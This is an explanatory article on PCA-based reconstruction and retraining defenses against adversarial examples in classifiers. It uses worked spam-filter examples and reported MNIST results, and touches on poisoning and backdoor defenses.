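# Reconstruction and retraining defenses against adversarial examples

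## What is an evasion attack, and what can a defender change?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email as spam or legitimate, or a photograph of a road sign as "stop" or "speed limit". Machine-learning classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, and an attacker can make them mislabel an input by altering it slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and they call the attempt to make a trained classifier mislabel it an evasion attack.

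Reconstruction and retraining are two kinds of defense against evasion attacks. A reconstruction defense cleans each incoming input and passes it to the existing classifier. A retraining defense replaces that classifier with one trained on reduced or transformed data, and applies the same transformation to each incoming input.

The problem is older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces it to a 1988 paper and to 2004 work on fooling linear spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently found an efficient way to compute inputs that fool neural networks and other classifiers. Christian Szegedy led one group and coined the term "adversarial examples". The other group tested its method on software that detects malicious PDF files and described it in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which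 Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) later posted online.

### From training data to prediction

In the training phase, an algorithm uses labelled data to adjust a classifier's parameters until the classifier labels most of that data correctly. In the classification phase, the parameters stay fixed and the classifier labels new inputs. Developers usually run the classifier on a separate set of labelled test inputs before they rely on it, to estimate how often it errs.

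Much of the early work on these defenses used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image has 28 × 28 greyscale pixels, so the classifier receives it as a list of 784 numbers, or a point in 784-dimensional space.

An evasion attack takes place entirely in the classification phase. The attacker changes a test input but not the training data or the model's parameters, whereas a poisoning attack corrupts the training data.

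### The shortest way across a boundary

The geometry is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and decides by the sign of the total. Suppose a spam filter describes each email by two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and blocks the email when the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 is positive. This score is usually written w·x + b, with weights w = (3, 4) and constant b = −5. An email at (2, 1) scores 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, so the filter blocks it.

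The spammer wants to push the score below zero with as little change as possible. The points with a score of exactly zero form a straight line, the decision boundary, and the shortest route to a line is the perpendicular. Its length is

|w·x + b| / ||w|| = 5 / √(3² + 4²) = 5 / 5 = 1.

The perpendicular to the line has the same direction as the weight vector, so the spammer lowers x₁ by 0.6 and x₂ by 0.8 and reaches (1.4, 0.2), where the score is zero. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) lengthens the step by 2 percent to cross the line. The longer step moves the email to (1.388, 0.184), where the score is −0.1, and the filter lets it through.

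A classifier with more than two classes has a boundary between the true class and each of the others. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) applies the same formula to each boundary, using the difference between the two classes' weights. An untargeted attack crosses the nearest boundary, while a targeted attack must reach a class the attacker has chosen, which usually requires a larger change to the input.

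### Norms and budgets

Which attack is smallest depends on the norm used to measure the change. The spam example uses straight-line distance, called the l2 norm. Many papers instead use the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. The spammer's step of (−0.6, −0.8) has an l2 norm of 1 and an l-infinity norm of 0.8. Lowering both numbers by 5 / (3 + 4), or about 0.71, also reaches the boundary, and this step is smaller under the l-infinity norm.

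The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. A budget in one norm does not carry over to another. For example, a change of 0.25 to every pixel of an MNIST image has an l-infinity norm of 0.25 and an l2 norm of 0.25 × √784 = 7. The usual norms also do not suit every application. Biggio and colleagues point out that a spammer may be able to change only a limited number of words before the message loses its meaning, and that someone disguising a malicious PDF can add content but cannot feasibly remove it.

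Small budgets do so much damage partly because images have so many pixels. If an attacker moves each of n coordinates by ε in the harmful direction, and the weights have average size m, the score of a linear classifier shifts by ε × m × n, while the l-infinity norm of the change stays at ε. Going from 2 coordinates to 784, with the same ε and m, multiplies the effect by 392. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) demonstrated this on a linear model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6 percent of the unmodified images and 99 percent after a change of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the digits readable to people.

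Goodfellow and his co-authors also argued that deep neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more non-linearity between them than along a random direction. This casts doubt on the explanation for deep networks but doesn't affect the arithmetic for linear classifiers.

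A neural network has no single set of weights to follow, so the attacker computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the network's error fastest. The fast gradient sign method, from the same 2014 paper, moves every pixel up or down by ε in one step, according to the sign of the gradient. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each.

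### Measuring the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. The model for 3s and 7s had a clean accuracy of 98.4 percent and a robust accuracy of 1 percent.

Many papers on defenses report the adversarial success rate instead of robust accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues define it over only the inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. If a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 570 of those, the success rate is 570 / 950, or 60 percent. Robust accuracy is 380 / 1,000, or 38 percent, if the 50 images misclassified before the attack still count as wrong. A defense can lower the success rate and still lose clean accuracy, so the success rate alone is not enough to judge it.

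Robust accuracy also depends on how strong the attack is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the average change that different attacks needed to fool a small convolutional network on MNIST, as a fraction of the image's l2 norm. The ratio was 1.0 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.2 for DeepFool. Some of that gap comes from the choice of norm, since the fast gradient sign method is built for l-infinity budgets. Even so, testing with only the weaker attack would have made the network seem much more robust than it was.

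### What the attacker knows

A claim that a defense works needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that without one, the claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The goals and capabilities here are mostly simple, since the attacker must cause a wrong label and stay within the budget. The attacker's knowledge varies more, and it determines which classifier they can use to compute the attack.

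| Attack | What the attacker knows | Classifier used to compute the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defense-unaware | The training data, architecture and settings of the original classifier, but not that a defense exists | A copy of the undefended classifier |
| Substitute-model | Some similar data, and perhaps the labels that the target returns to queries | A classifier of the attacker's own |
| White-box | The classifier, all its parameters and the defense | The defended system itself |

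Bhagoji and colleagues call the defense-unaware setting "classifier mismatch", while others call it "vanilla" or "zero-knowledge". Substitute-model attacks are often classed as black-box attacks. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defense it faces, which generally requires white-box or near-white-box knowledge. NIST recommends testing with strong adaptive attacks because defenses have repeatedly done well against weak attackers and then failed against better ones.

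### Why adversarial examples transfer

An attacker who computes a perturbation on one classifier and uses it against another relies on transfer. In the spam example, suppose a second company trains a filter on different mail and arrives at the score 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 6.5. This filter gives the original email 4.5 and blocks it, but gives the modified email about −0.4 and lets it through, although the spammer never examined this filter. Transfer can work here because both filters learned to rely on the same two quantities in roughly the same proportion, so the change that lowered the first filter's score also lowers the second's.

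Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a similar explanation for neural networks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Image data contain patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Networks trained separately learn many of the same patterns, so one perturbation reverses them for all the networks.

To test the idea, they slightly perturbed each training image from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, until a standard network assigned it to a different class, chosen at random. They then relabelled the image with that class. Nearly every label in the new set looked wrong to a person. Yet a fresh network trained only on this set classified 63.3 percent of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent by chance, so the perturbations must have carried real information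 about the classes. In a related experiment with five network designs, the original network's adversarial examples transferred most often to the designs that learned most from such mislabelled data.

This is good evidence for one cause of transfer, and Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that it is the only cause of adversarial examples. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) write that transfer also depends on how vulnerable the target is to begin with and how complex the attacker's substitute is. Similarity of design helps too. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between smaller and larger networks of the same family.

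Transfer remains a practical problem. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes images computed on publicly available models that fooled closed commercial ones. However, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given example would fool a given unseen model.

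A failed transfer attack is hard to interpret. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) notes that a low success rate may reflect a poor match between the source and target models rather than a robust target. The same caution applies to a defense tested only against defense-unaware attacks. These are also transfer attacks, because the attacker computes them on the undefended classifier and submits them to the defended one.

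### Principal component analysis

This comparison begins with defenses that use principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to describe data with fewer numbers. As an example, we can use the four points (1, 1), (5, 5), (2.5, 3.5) and (3.5, 2.5) in the plane.

PCA first centres the data by subtracting the average, (3, 3), which leaves (−2, −2), (2, 2), (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). It then finds the direction along which the centred points spread out most, which here is the rising diagonal, with a variance of 4. The direction of greatest remaining variance, at right angles to the first, is the falling diagonal, with a variance of 0.25. These directions are the principal components. In general, they are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, the table of how each pair of coordinates varies together, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them.

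The last step is to keep the first k components and discard the rest. With k = 1, we keep only the position along the rising diagonal, which accounts for 4 / 4.25, or 94 percent, of the variance. A new point at (5.5, 4.5) is about 2.83 from the centre along the rising diagonal. We can store that number or convert it back into a point in the original plane, (5, 5). Either way, the point loses its component along the falling diagonal, (0.5, −0.5).

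On MNIST, Bhagoji and colleagues needed 331 of the 784 principal components to keep 99 percent of the variance. PCA doesn't use the labels, so a direction with little variance may still help distinguish the classes.

### Two places to act

PCA had long been a preprocessing step for high-dimensional data when Bhagoji and Mittal (2016) proposed it as a defense in a security seminar talk, *Dimensionality reduction as a defense against evasion attacks on machine learning classifiers*. One of their slides shows an adversarial input entering a trained classifier and marks two places where a defender can intervene. The defender can transform the input before it reaches the classifier, in which case the classifier can keep its trained parameters. The defender can also replace the classifier by training a new one.

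## How do reconstruction and retraining work, and which phase does each change?

In their 2016 talk, Bhagoji and Mittal called one defense "reconstruction-based" and the other "re-training based". Both begin with the same PCA of the training data.

The perturbations in known attacks had low variance, so in the talk Bhagoji and Mittal expected reconstruction to remove them by discarding the low-variance directions. For retraining, they pointed to a wider margin (the distance between a classifier's boundary and the nearest training points).

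### Three procedures

The defender first subtracts the average from the training data, finds the principal components and chooses a number k to keep. The top k components become the columns of a matrix Uₖ. For MNIST with k = 331, Uₖ has 784 rows and 331 columns.

For a centred input x, Uₖᵀx is the list of its k coordinates along the kept components. Multiplying that list by Uₖ gives UₖUₖᵀx, a point in the original 784-dimensional space without the part of x that lay in the discarded directions. The defender computes Uₖ once from the training data and uses it for every later input.

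Reconstruction has two steps, both of which take place when an input arrives:

1. Replace the input x with UₖUₖᵀx, whether or not x is adversarial.
2. Give the result to the frozen classifier, the one trained on the original data, and return its label.

Retraining on coordinates, the version in the talk, needs a new classifier:

1. Convert every training input to its k coordinates, Uₖᵀx.
2. Train a new classifier on these shorter lists, with the original labels.
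3. Convert every later input to its k coordinates and give them to the new classifier.

Bhagoji and colleagues added a second version in 2017, retraining on projected inputs:

1. Replace every training input with its projection, UₖUₖᵀx, which still has 784 numbers.
2. Train a new classifier on the projections.
3. Project every later input in the same way and give it to the new classifier.

Like a reconstruction defense, retraining on projected inputs turns a test input x into UₖUₖᵀx. It counts as retraining because its classifier's parameters are learned from projected data, whereas a reconstruction defense uses parameters learned from the original data.

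The choice between retraining on PCA coordinates and retraining on projected inputs is partly practical. Bhagoji and colleagues preferred coordinates because shorter inputs need less computation. One of their networks had 100 neurons in its first hidden layer, which takes 78,400 weights for 784 inputs but only 33,100 for 331. Projected inputs are still images, so they suit convolutional networks, which detect patterns among neighbouring pixels that a list of PCA coordinates doesn't have.

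### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on four emails, each described by two centred numbers, x₁ and x₂. The spam emails are at (2, 0) and (2.5, 3.5), and the legitimate ones are at (−1.5, −0.5) and (−3, −3). The filter is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the two classes with the widest possible margin. After training, it gives each email the score 14x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 and blocks the email if the score is positive.

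The first principal component is the rising diagonal, which accounts for 93 percent of the variance. If the company keeps only that component, projection replaces both numbers with their average.

A new spam email at (1.4, 1.7) scores 20. A spammer who knows the filter but not the defense moves the email straight towards the boundary and slightly past it, to (−0.07, 1.49). The email now scores −1, so the undefended filter lets it through.

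With reconstruction, the altered email becomes (0.71, 0.71). The old filter gives this point a score of about 8.4 and blocks it.

To retrain on coordinates, the company describes each training email by its position along the diagonal and trains a new SVM on those positions. The spam emails are at 1.41 and 4.24 and the legitimate ones are at −1.41 and −4.24, so the new SVM's boundary is at zero. The altered email is at about 1.0, on the spam side, so the new filter also blocks it.

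The two defenses can classify the same email differently. Reconstruction moves an email at (0.3, −0.1) to (0.1, 0.1), since its coordinates average 0.1. The old filter scores the new point at −1.4 and lets the email through. The retrained filter blocks it because its position on the diagonal is above zero. The results differ because reconstruction keeps the old filter's constant of −3, which suited data that varied in both directions, while retraining moves the boundary to the midpoint between the projected classes.

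The same holds for any linear classifier with weights w and constant b, because

w·(UₖUₖᵀx) + b = (UₖUₖᵀw)·x + b.

Reconstruction therefore has the same effect as deleting the discarded directions from the old weights and leaving everything else unchanged. In the example, the weights (14, 2) become (8, 8) and the constant stays at −3. Retraining fits new values for the remaining weights and the constant.

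The margin falls from 1.77 to 1.41 here, since projection can only bring points closer together. Retraining on fewer dimensions can widen an SVM's margin only if the SVM allows some training points inside the margin or on the wrong side of the decision boundary, as most SVMs do in practice.

### When the two forms of retraining coincide

Bhagoji and colleagues point out that both forms of retraining produce the same classifier in some cases, including linear SVMs with l2 regularization. This regularization adds a penalty to the training objective that grows with the squared l2 norm of the weights, which pushes the weights toward smaller values.

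To see why they coincide, let v be the weights of an SVM that works on the coordinates Uₖᵀx. Its score is v·(Uₖᵀx) + b, which equals (Uₖv)·x + b, so it is also a linear classifier in the original space, with weights Uₖv. The columns of Uₖ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so Uₖv has the same norm as v, and therefore the same penalty.

Let w be the weights of an SVM trained on projected inputs. We can write w as Uₖv + r, where r is orthogonal to all the kept components. Projected training data have no component along r, so r does not affect any training score. But r does add to the penalty, which is proportional to ||v||² + ||r||². Training therefore sets r to zero, which leaves the same problem that the first SVM solved.

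In the spam example, the projected training emails are (1, 1), (3, 3), (−1, −1) and (−3, −3). The weights (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (2, −1) all give these emails scores of 1, 3, −1 and −3. Their squared norms are 0.5, 1 and 5, so regularization selects (0.5, 0.5), which has the smallest norm. The SVM on coordinates has the same weights when expressed in the original space.

The choice of weights matters if the defender forgets to project a test input. With weights (0.5, 0.5), the altered email at (−0.07, 1.49) scores 0.71 even without projection, and the filter blocks it. With weights (1, 0), it scores −0.07 and gets through.

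Neural networks have no such guarantee. Training usually starts from random weights, and gradient descent generally leaves them unchanged along directions in which the training data never vary. Unless regularization shrinks these weights, they still affect the network's output on unprojected inputs. The two forms of retraining can also produce different networks.

### The 2017 paper developed only retraining

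The talk presented both defenses, but the paper by Bhagoji and colleagues develops only the retrained forms and extends them from PCA to any linear transformation. The defender chooses a matrix B based on the properties of the data, trains a classifier on the data transformed by B, and applies B to every later input.

They argue that ordinary training does not specifically favor transformations that improve robustness, because it optimizes for accuracy on unmodified data. This answers an objection they raise themselves, that an SVM or a neural network could learn the transformation without help because both begin with a linear operation.

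A transformation can change the retrained classifier without discarding any information. For an SVM, Bhagoji and colleagues show that training on data transformed by an invertible B is the same as training on the original data with a different penalty. With w = Bᵀu, where u is the weight vector for the transformed data, the penalty ½wᵀw becomes ½wᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹w. For example, if B halves one coordinate, the penalty on that coordinate's weight becomes four times as large, so the new classifier relies on that coordinate less.

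A reconstruction defense must lose or alter some information in the input to have any effect. If a defender applies an invertible transformation and then reverses it, the frozen classifier receives exactly the input that the attacker sent. Retraining, by contrast, can also work by changing how much the classifier relies on each feature.

### Training on a transformation that is hard to reverse

In *Using Non-invertible Data Transformations to Build Adversarial-Robust Neural Networks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2016) also trained a network on reduced data, but they rejected plain PCA because it is too easy to reverse. An attacker could compute adversarial coordinates for the reduced network and then convert them back into an image with the transpose of the PCA matrix. When Wang and colleagues did this on MNIST, a standard network misclassified 66 percent of the resulting images.

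They therefore wanted a non-invertible transformation, meaning one whose reversal is either computationally intractable or very inaccurate. They tried two:

- The designed linear mapping (DLM) reduces each image to 100 numbers. Some are PCA coordinates, and the rest come from a matrix with highly correlated columns. The method then adds random noise.
- DrLIM, an existing method, trains a convolutional network to map similar images to nearby points and dissimilar images to distant ones. Wang and colleagues treated two images as similar if they had the same label.

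The adversarial digits were computed on a standard, undefended network, which misclassified 90 percent of them. A DLM network with half its numbers from PCA and the lower of two noise levels misclassified 29 percent of them and 2.6 percent of unmodified digits. A network that had adversarial training, meaning its training set included adversarial examples, misclassified 25 percent of the adversarial digits. The DrLIM network did best, at 14 percent, but its data covered only five of the ten digits, which is an easier task.

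These attacks were all defense-unaware. In the same paper, a defense-aware attack that used the adversarially trained network's own gradients raised that network's error from 25 to 78 percent. Wang and colleagues did not run the corresponding test on their own defenses, arguing that a non-invertible transformation stops the gradient from reaching the input.

Being unable to reverse the transformation does not stop an attacker, who only needs to know how a small change in the input changes the output. If the transformation multiplies the input by a matrix C, the chain rule gives the gradient at the input as Cᵀ times the gradient at the reduced data. The DrLIM transformation is itself a neural network, so an attacker can compute its gradient in the usual way. Wang and colleagues object to an earlier defense that put a denoising network in front of the classifier, because an attacker who knows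 both parts can treat them as a single, longer network. This objection also applies to their own defense.

### Phase changed and attack addressed

Bhagoji and colleagues describe their defense as "targeting both the classification and the training phase", meaning that the defender makes changes in both phases. The defense addresses only evasion attacks, which occur in the classification phase, and the paper assumes that attackers leave the training data alone.

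Reconstruction changes only the classification phase. The defender needs data to compute the principal components, but the classifier's parameters don't change, so a company can add reconstruction to a classifier that someone else trained.

Retraining changes both the training phase, where it produces new parameters, and the classification phase, where it transforms each input before the new classifier labels it. The transformation is necessary when the classifier works on coordinates, because a network built for 331 numbers cannot accept 784.

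An evasion attack comes after training, but it exploits a decision boundary that training determines. The defender can either alter the inputs before they reach the classifier (reconstruction) or train a classifier with a different boundary (retraining).

### Attacks on the training data

Some poisoning attacks corrupt the training data to lower a classifier's overall accuracy, and others to change the labels it gives particular test inputs.

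A backdoor attack combines poisoning with a change at test time. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, to some of the training images so that the classifier learns to associate it with a chosen label. The trained classifier behaves normally on clean images, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. If the chosen label is "dog", the attacker can later add the patch to a picture of a church, and the classifier will label it "dog".

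The PCA defenses against evasion rely on clean training data, so an attacker who can insert data may be able to distort the principal components. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes how Rubinstein and colleagues sharply reduced the performance of a PCA-based detector by adding a small portion of poisoned data to its training set.

### Dimension reduction against poisoning

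Reducing the data before training can still weaken some poisoning attacks. Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2022) tested this in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one, or the most common label among the closest few. Their attacker knows the whole training set, can insert a limited number of examples, and wants the classifier to give a chosen label to as many inputs as possible from a target list.

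When a single neighbour decides the label, an attacker can determine a target input's label by inserting an example closer to it than its current nearest neighbour. The positions that are close enough form a ball around each target, so the best place for an inserted example is where the most balls overlap.

Capturing several targets with one inserted example is easier in higher dimensions. Vartanian and colleagues drew random points from a normal distribution and let the attacker insert one example against ten targets. It captured 2.7 targets on average in two dimensions and all ten in 32. The distances between points help explain this. In 32 dimensions, a point from this distribution is typically about √32, or 5.7, from the centre and about √64, or 8, from another such point, so one inserted example near the centre can be closer to many targets than most real training examples are.

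Vartanian and colleagues then used PCA on real data. On MNIST, they trained on 10,000 images and gave each attacker 50 target images. With all 784 dimensions, ten inserted images were enough to change the labels of more than half the targets. Reducing the data to 32 dimensions lowered the attacker's effectiveness by 26 percent with one inserted image and by 12 percent with 20. The classifier's ordinary error rate rose only from 10.2 to 10.3 percent.

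The defense reduced accuracy more on HAPT, a set of smartphone motion-sensor recordings, where ordinary error rose from 8.7 to 11.1 percent while the attacker's effectiveness fell by only 8 to 11 percent. Using far fewer dimensions also reduced accuracy, and the error on MNIST roughly doubled at eight dimensions. PCA weakened the attack in these experiments but did not stop it, and on MNIST it helped less when the attacker could insert more images.

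*The poison of dimensionality* (2024) describes dimension reduction as a way to shrink the attack surface, meaning the ways an attacker can affect a system. In its experiments, the best number of dimensions fell as the number of poisoned examples rose. A defender who expects heavier poisoning should therefore keep fewer dimensions, although the amount of poisoning is usually unknown.

*Dimensionality reduction, regularization, and generalization in overparameterized regressions* (2020) analyses linear regression on PCA coordinates and finds that it resists poisoning when every component kept has far more variance than the attacker's changes can produce. Keeping a low-variance component makes the attack much more powerful.

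In all this work, the defender trains on reduced data, much as in retraining against evasion. But the attack is different, and success against one attack is not evidence of success against the other.

### Cleaning the training data

A defender can also look for poisoned examples and remove them before training. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, calls this training data sanitization. Sanitization relies on poisoned examples being outliers, and it leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* describes an attack by Koh and colleagues that defeats such a filter by placing the poisoned examples close to clean ones.

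Purification keeps the training examples and tries to clean them. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) applies it to clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images have correct labels and look normal but contain small perturbations that cause the trained classifier to mislabel one particular test input. The defense adds random noise to every training image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a generative model that has learned to turn noisy images into realistic ones. This tends to remove the attacker's perturbation too. The defense then trains a classifier on the cleaned images.

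Hong and colleagues tested the defense against seven attacks and reduced their success rates to between 0 and 16 percent. One attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier succeeded every time without the defense. With the lowest noise level, it succeeded 4 percent of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 93.5 to 93.3 percent. Much stronger noise lowered the success rate only slightly further, to 1 percent, but reduced clean accuracy to 79.2 percent.

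The defense also offers a provable guarantee, but only if the defender trains many classifiers, each on a differently noised and denoised copy of the data, and takes a majority vote. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 small CIFAR-10 models for this, which took 1.7 days on one graphics processor. A single model often stopped the attacks they tested, but it lacks the guarantee.

Some defenses borrow the idea of cleaning inputs from defenses against evasion, but clean the training data instead of test inputs. These are not retraining defenses in the sense used here, because the classifier receives later inputs untransformed. *DataElixir* (2023) similarly applies diffusion models to datasets with backdoors, so developers can clean the data once and then train any number of models on it.

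### Cleaning test inputs against backdoors

A backdoor does nothing until the attacker presents the trigger, so a defender can also act at test time, after the poisoning has succeeded. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) propose such a defense in *SemPurify*. They assume that the defender cannot inspect the model or its training data and does not know which inputs contain a trigger. The defense therefore processes every input, in three stages:

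1. A separate image-tagging model extracts a description of the image, both as words such as "church" and "tower" and as a list of numerical features.
2. Blurring or a similar transformation disrupts the trigger, along with some of the detail in the image.
3. A diffusion model restores the detail, using the description as a guide to what the image should contain.

The restored image then goes to the original model, which still contains the backdoor. Yu and colleagues tested the defense on image classifiers after attackers had poisoned 5 percent of the training data. One trigger was a patch of 2 × 2 pixels on a 32 × 32 image. They report that the defense reliably removed backdoors while preserving the content of the images. The defense depends on a tagging model that the attacker has not compromised. If the tagger also responded to the trigger, its description could guide the diffusion model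 towards the wrong content.

This is a reconstruction defense under the definition used here, even though the attack began in the training phase. It maps each input back into the original space and leaves the classifier frozen.

A purifier built to counter evasion attacks may not work against backdoors. *Mask and Restore* (2023) tested DiffPure, a diffusion-based method designed for imperceptible perturbations, and found that it had difficulty removing triggers completely. Simple blurring, when strong enough to disable the trigger, also lowered accuracy on clean images. *Mask and Restore* instead locates the likely trigger and restores only that region. Yu and colleagues object that this approach struggles when the trigger is spread across the whole image.

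The table below lists what each defense changes and which attack it addresses.

| Defense | Change in the training phase | Change in the classification phase | Attack addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction with PCA | None | Project each input, then use the frozen classifier | Evasion |
| Retraining with PCA, on coordinates or projected inputs | Train a new classifier on the reduced data | Reduce each input in the same way | Evasion |
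| Non-invertible transformation (Wang and colleagues) | Train a new network on the transformed data | Transform each input in the same way | Evasion |
| PCA before nearest-neighbour classification (Vartanian and colleagues) | Store the training examples in reduced form | Reduce each input in the same way | Poisoning |
| Purified training data (Hong and colleagues) | Add noise to the training data, denoise them and train on the result | None | Clean-label poisoning |
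| Purified test inputs (Yu and colleagues) | None | Blur and restore each input, then use the frozen classifier | Backdoors |

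## How well did the two versions of the PCA defense hold up?

In the 2016 talk, Bhagoji and Mittal tested both defenses on MNIST digits. With a neural network, retraining did much better than reconstruction:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Misclassified under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.71% | 96.86% |
| Reconstruction | 96.43% | 33.77% |
| Retraining | 97.19% | 7.17% |

Retraining also lost less accuracy on clean images, about half a percentage point compared with 1.3 points for reconstruction. A likely reason is that the frozen network received projected images that differed from its training images, while the new network had been trained on PCA-reduced data.

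With a linear SVM, the two defenses nearly tied. According to the slides, the attack fooled the undefended SVM on 92.33 percent of the digits, compared with 10.39 percent after reconstruction and 9.43 percent after retraining. This small difference is uncertain because the slide with the 9.43 percent figure has "Re-training" in its title but "Reconstruction" as a label in its plot. If the label is correct, both figures may describe reconstruction.

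Reconstruction was less effective on HAR, the smartphone motion-sensor recordings. It lowered an SVM's misclassification rate from 77.88 to 28.74 percent.

### An attack computed on another model

These attacks were all defense-unaware, which may have favored retraining. A reconstruction defense keeps the classifier that the attacker used to compute the perturbation. Projection removes part of the perturbation, but the rest still pushes the input towards that classifier's decision boundary. A retrained network has different parameters, so the attack must also transfer to a new model. Some of the difference between 33.77 and 7.17 percent may therefore come from the change of model rather than the reduced data.

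Training a second network on the full images and testing it on the same adversarial digits would separate the two effects, but the talk reports no such control. The near-tie for the SVM is at least consistent with a transfer effect. Retraining an SVM may change the target less than retraining a network, because an SVM trained twice on the same data ends up essentially the same, while two networks trained from different random weights usually end up with different parameters.

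A white-box attack avoids the problem because the attacker computes the perturbation on the defended system. In the spam example, the new spam email at (1.4, 1.7) is 1.41 from the undefended filter's boundary. Both defenses project emails onto the rising diagonal, so an attacker who knows this lowers x₁ and x₂ by equal amounts. The email then has to move 1.93 to evade the filter with reconstruction and 2.19 to evade the retrained filter. The defenses increase the distance needed for evasion by 36 and 55 percent, but the attacker still succeeds.

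In the talk, Bhagoji and Mittal outlined the same strategy, in which the attacker concentrates the perturbation in the directions that PCA keeps. They said ongoing evaluations suggested the defenses would still be effective, but gave no figures.

### Retraining against an attacker who knows the defense

In their 2017 paper, Bhagoji and colleagues tested retraining on a linear SVM with the optimal white-box attack, which takes the shortest step across the retrained classifier's boundary. At an l2 budget of 0.5, the attack succeeded 99.04 percent of the time without a defense and 19.75 percent of the time against an SVM retrained on 80 principal components. (The paper's first version gives the same figures for 70 components.) An attack designed without knowledge of the defense succeeded about 2 percent of the time at the same budget, so knowing the defense made the attacker roughly ten times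 as successful.

The difference was larger at higher budgets. At a budget of 1.0, a defense-unaware attack succeeded 1.85 percent of the time against an SVM with 50 components. A white-box attacker needed a budget of only 0.95 to fool the same SVM on half the test set.

Bhagoji and colleagues put more weight on how large a budget an attack needs to reach a given success rate than on how often it succeeds at a fixed budget. Success often rises steeply within a narrow range of budgets, so a small change in the chosen budget can make a defense look much better or worse. The table below gives some of their white-box results on MNIST from the first version of the paper.

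| Classifier | Norm | Components kept | Attack success | Budget without defense | Budget with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | l2 | 50 | 50% | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Linear SVM | l2 | 70 | 90% | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Neural network | l2 | 30 | 60% | 0.82 | 1.43 |
| Neural network | l2 | 30 | 90% | 1.43 | 2.45 |
| Neural network | l-infinity | 50 | 90% | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The SVM gained the most, with attacks requiring four to six times the budget. Its clean accuracy fell from 91.5 to about 90 percent with 50 components. In the sample images, changes became visible at an l2 budget of roughly 1.3 to 1.5, so an attack could fool the undefended SVM invisibly but needed a visible change to reach a 90 percent success rate against the retrained one.

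The SVM worked best with 30 to 50 components. Keeping more than 50 added little clean accuracy. Going below 30 added almost no robustness, and clean accuracy fell to 77.79 percent with only ten components.

The neural network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Its l2 results come from the fast gradient attack, a version of the fast gradient sign method that takes one step of fixed l2 length. Retraining raised the budget the attacker needed by about 70 percent, but it helped less as the attacker's budget grew. At a budget of 1.44, retraining on 30 components lowered the attack's success rate from 91.95 to 43.41 percent. At 2.05, it lowered the rate only from 98.02 to 82.25 percent. Under the l-infinity norm, retraining raised the budget the attacker needed by only 25 percent.

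The final version of the paper also used the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack. Its inventors, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe it as a search for the input x′ that minimizes

||x′ − x||² + c·ℓ(x′).

The first term is the squared l2 size of the change. The second is positive while the target class scores below some other class, and it falls as that gap narrows. The attack uses gradient descent to find x′ and repeats the search with different values of c to balance the two terms. Another setting determines how far the target class's score must exceed every other class's score. At its lowest value, the attack stops when the target class scores only slightly higher than the rest.

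At an l2 budget of 1.0, this attack succeeded on about 65 percent of the digits against the undefended network. Retraining on 40 components lowered that to 29.5 percent and reduced clean accuracy from 97.47 to 96.71 percent. This is better evidence for retraining than the 7.17 percent in the talk, because the attacker knew the defense and used an iterative attack.

The defense helped less on HAR than it did for the SVM on digits. With 30 components, the budget needed for a 90 percent success rate rose from 0.65 to 1.26, while clean accuracy fell from 96.7 to 91.1 percent. According to a caption in the first version, this attack was computed on the original classifier. If so, an attacker who knew the defense would probably have needed a smaller budget.

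### What the 2017 paper claimed

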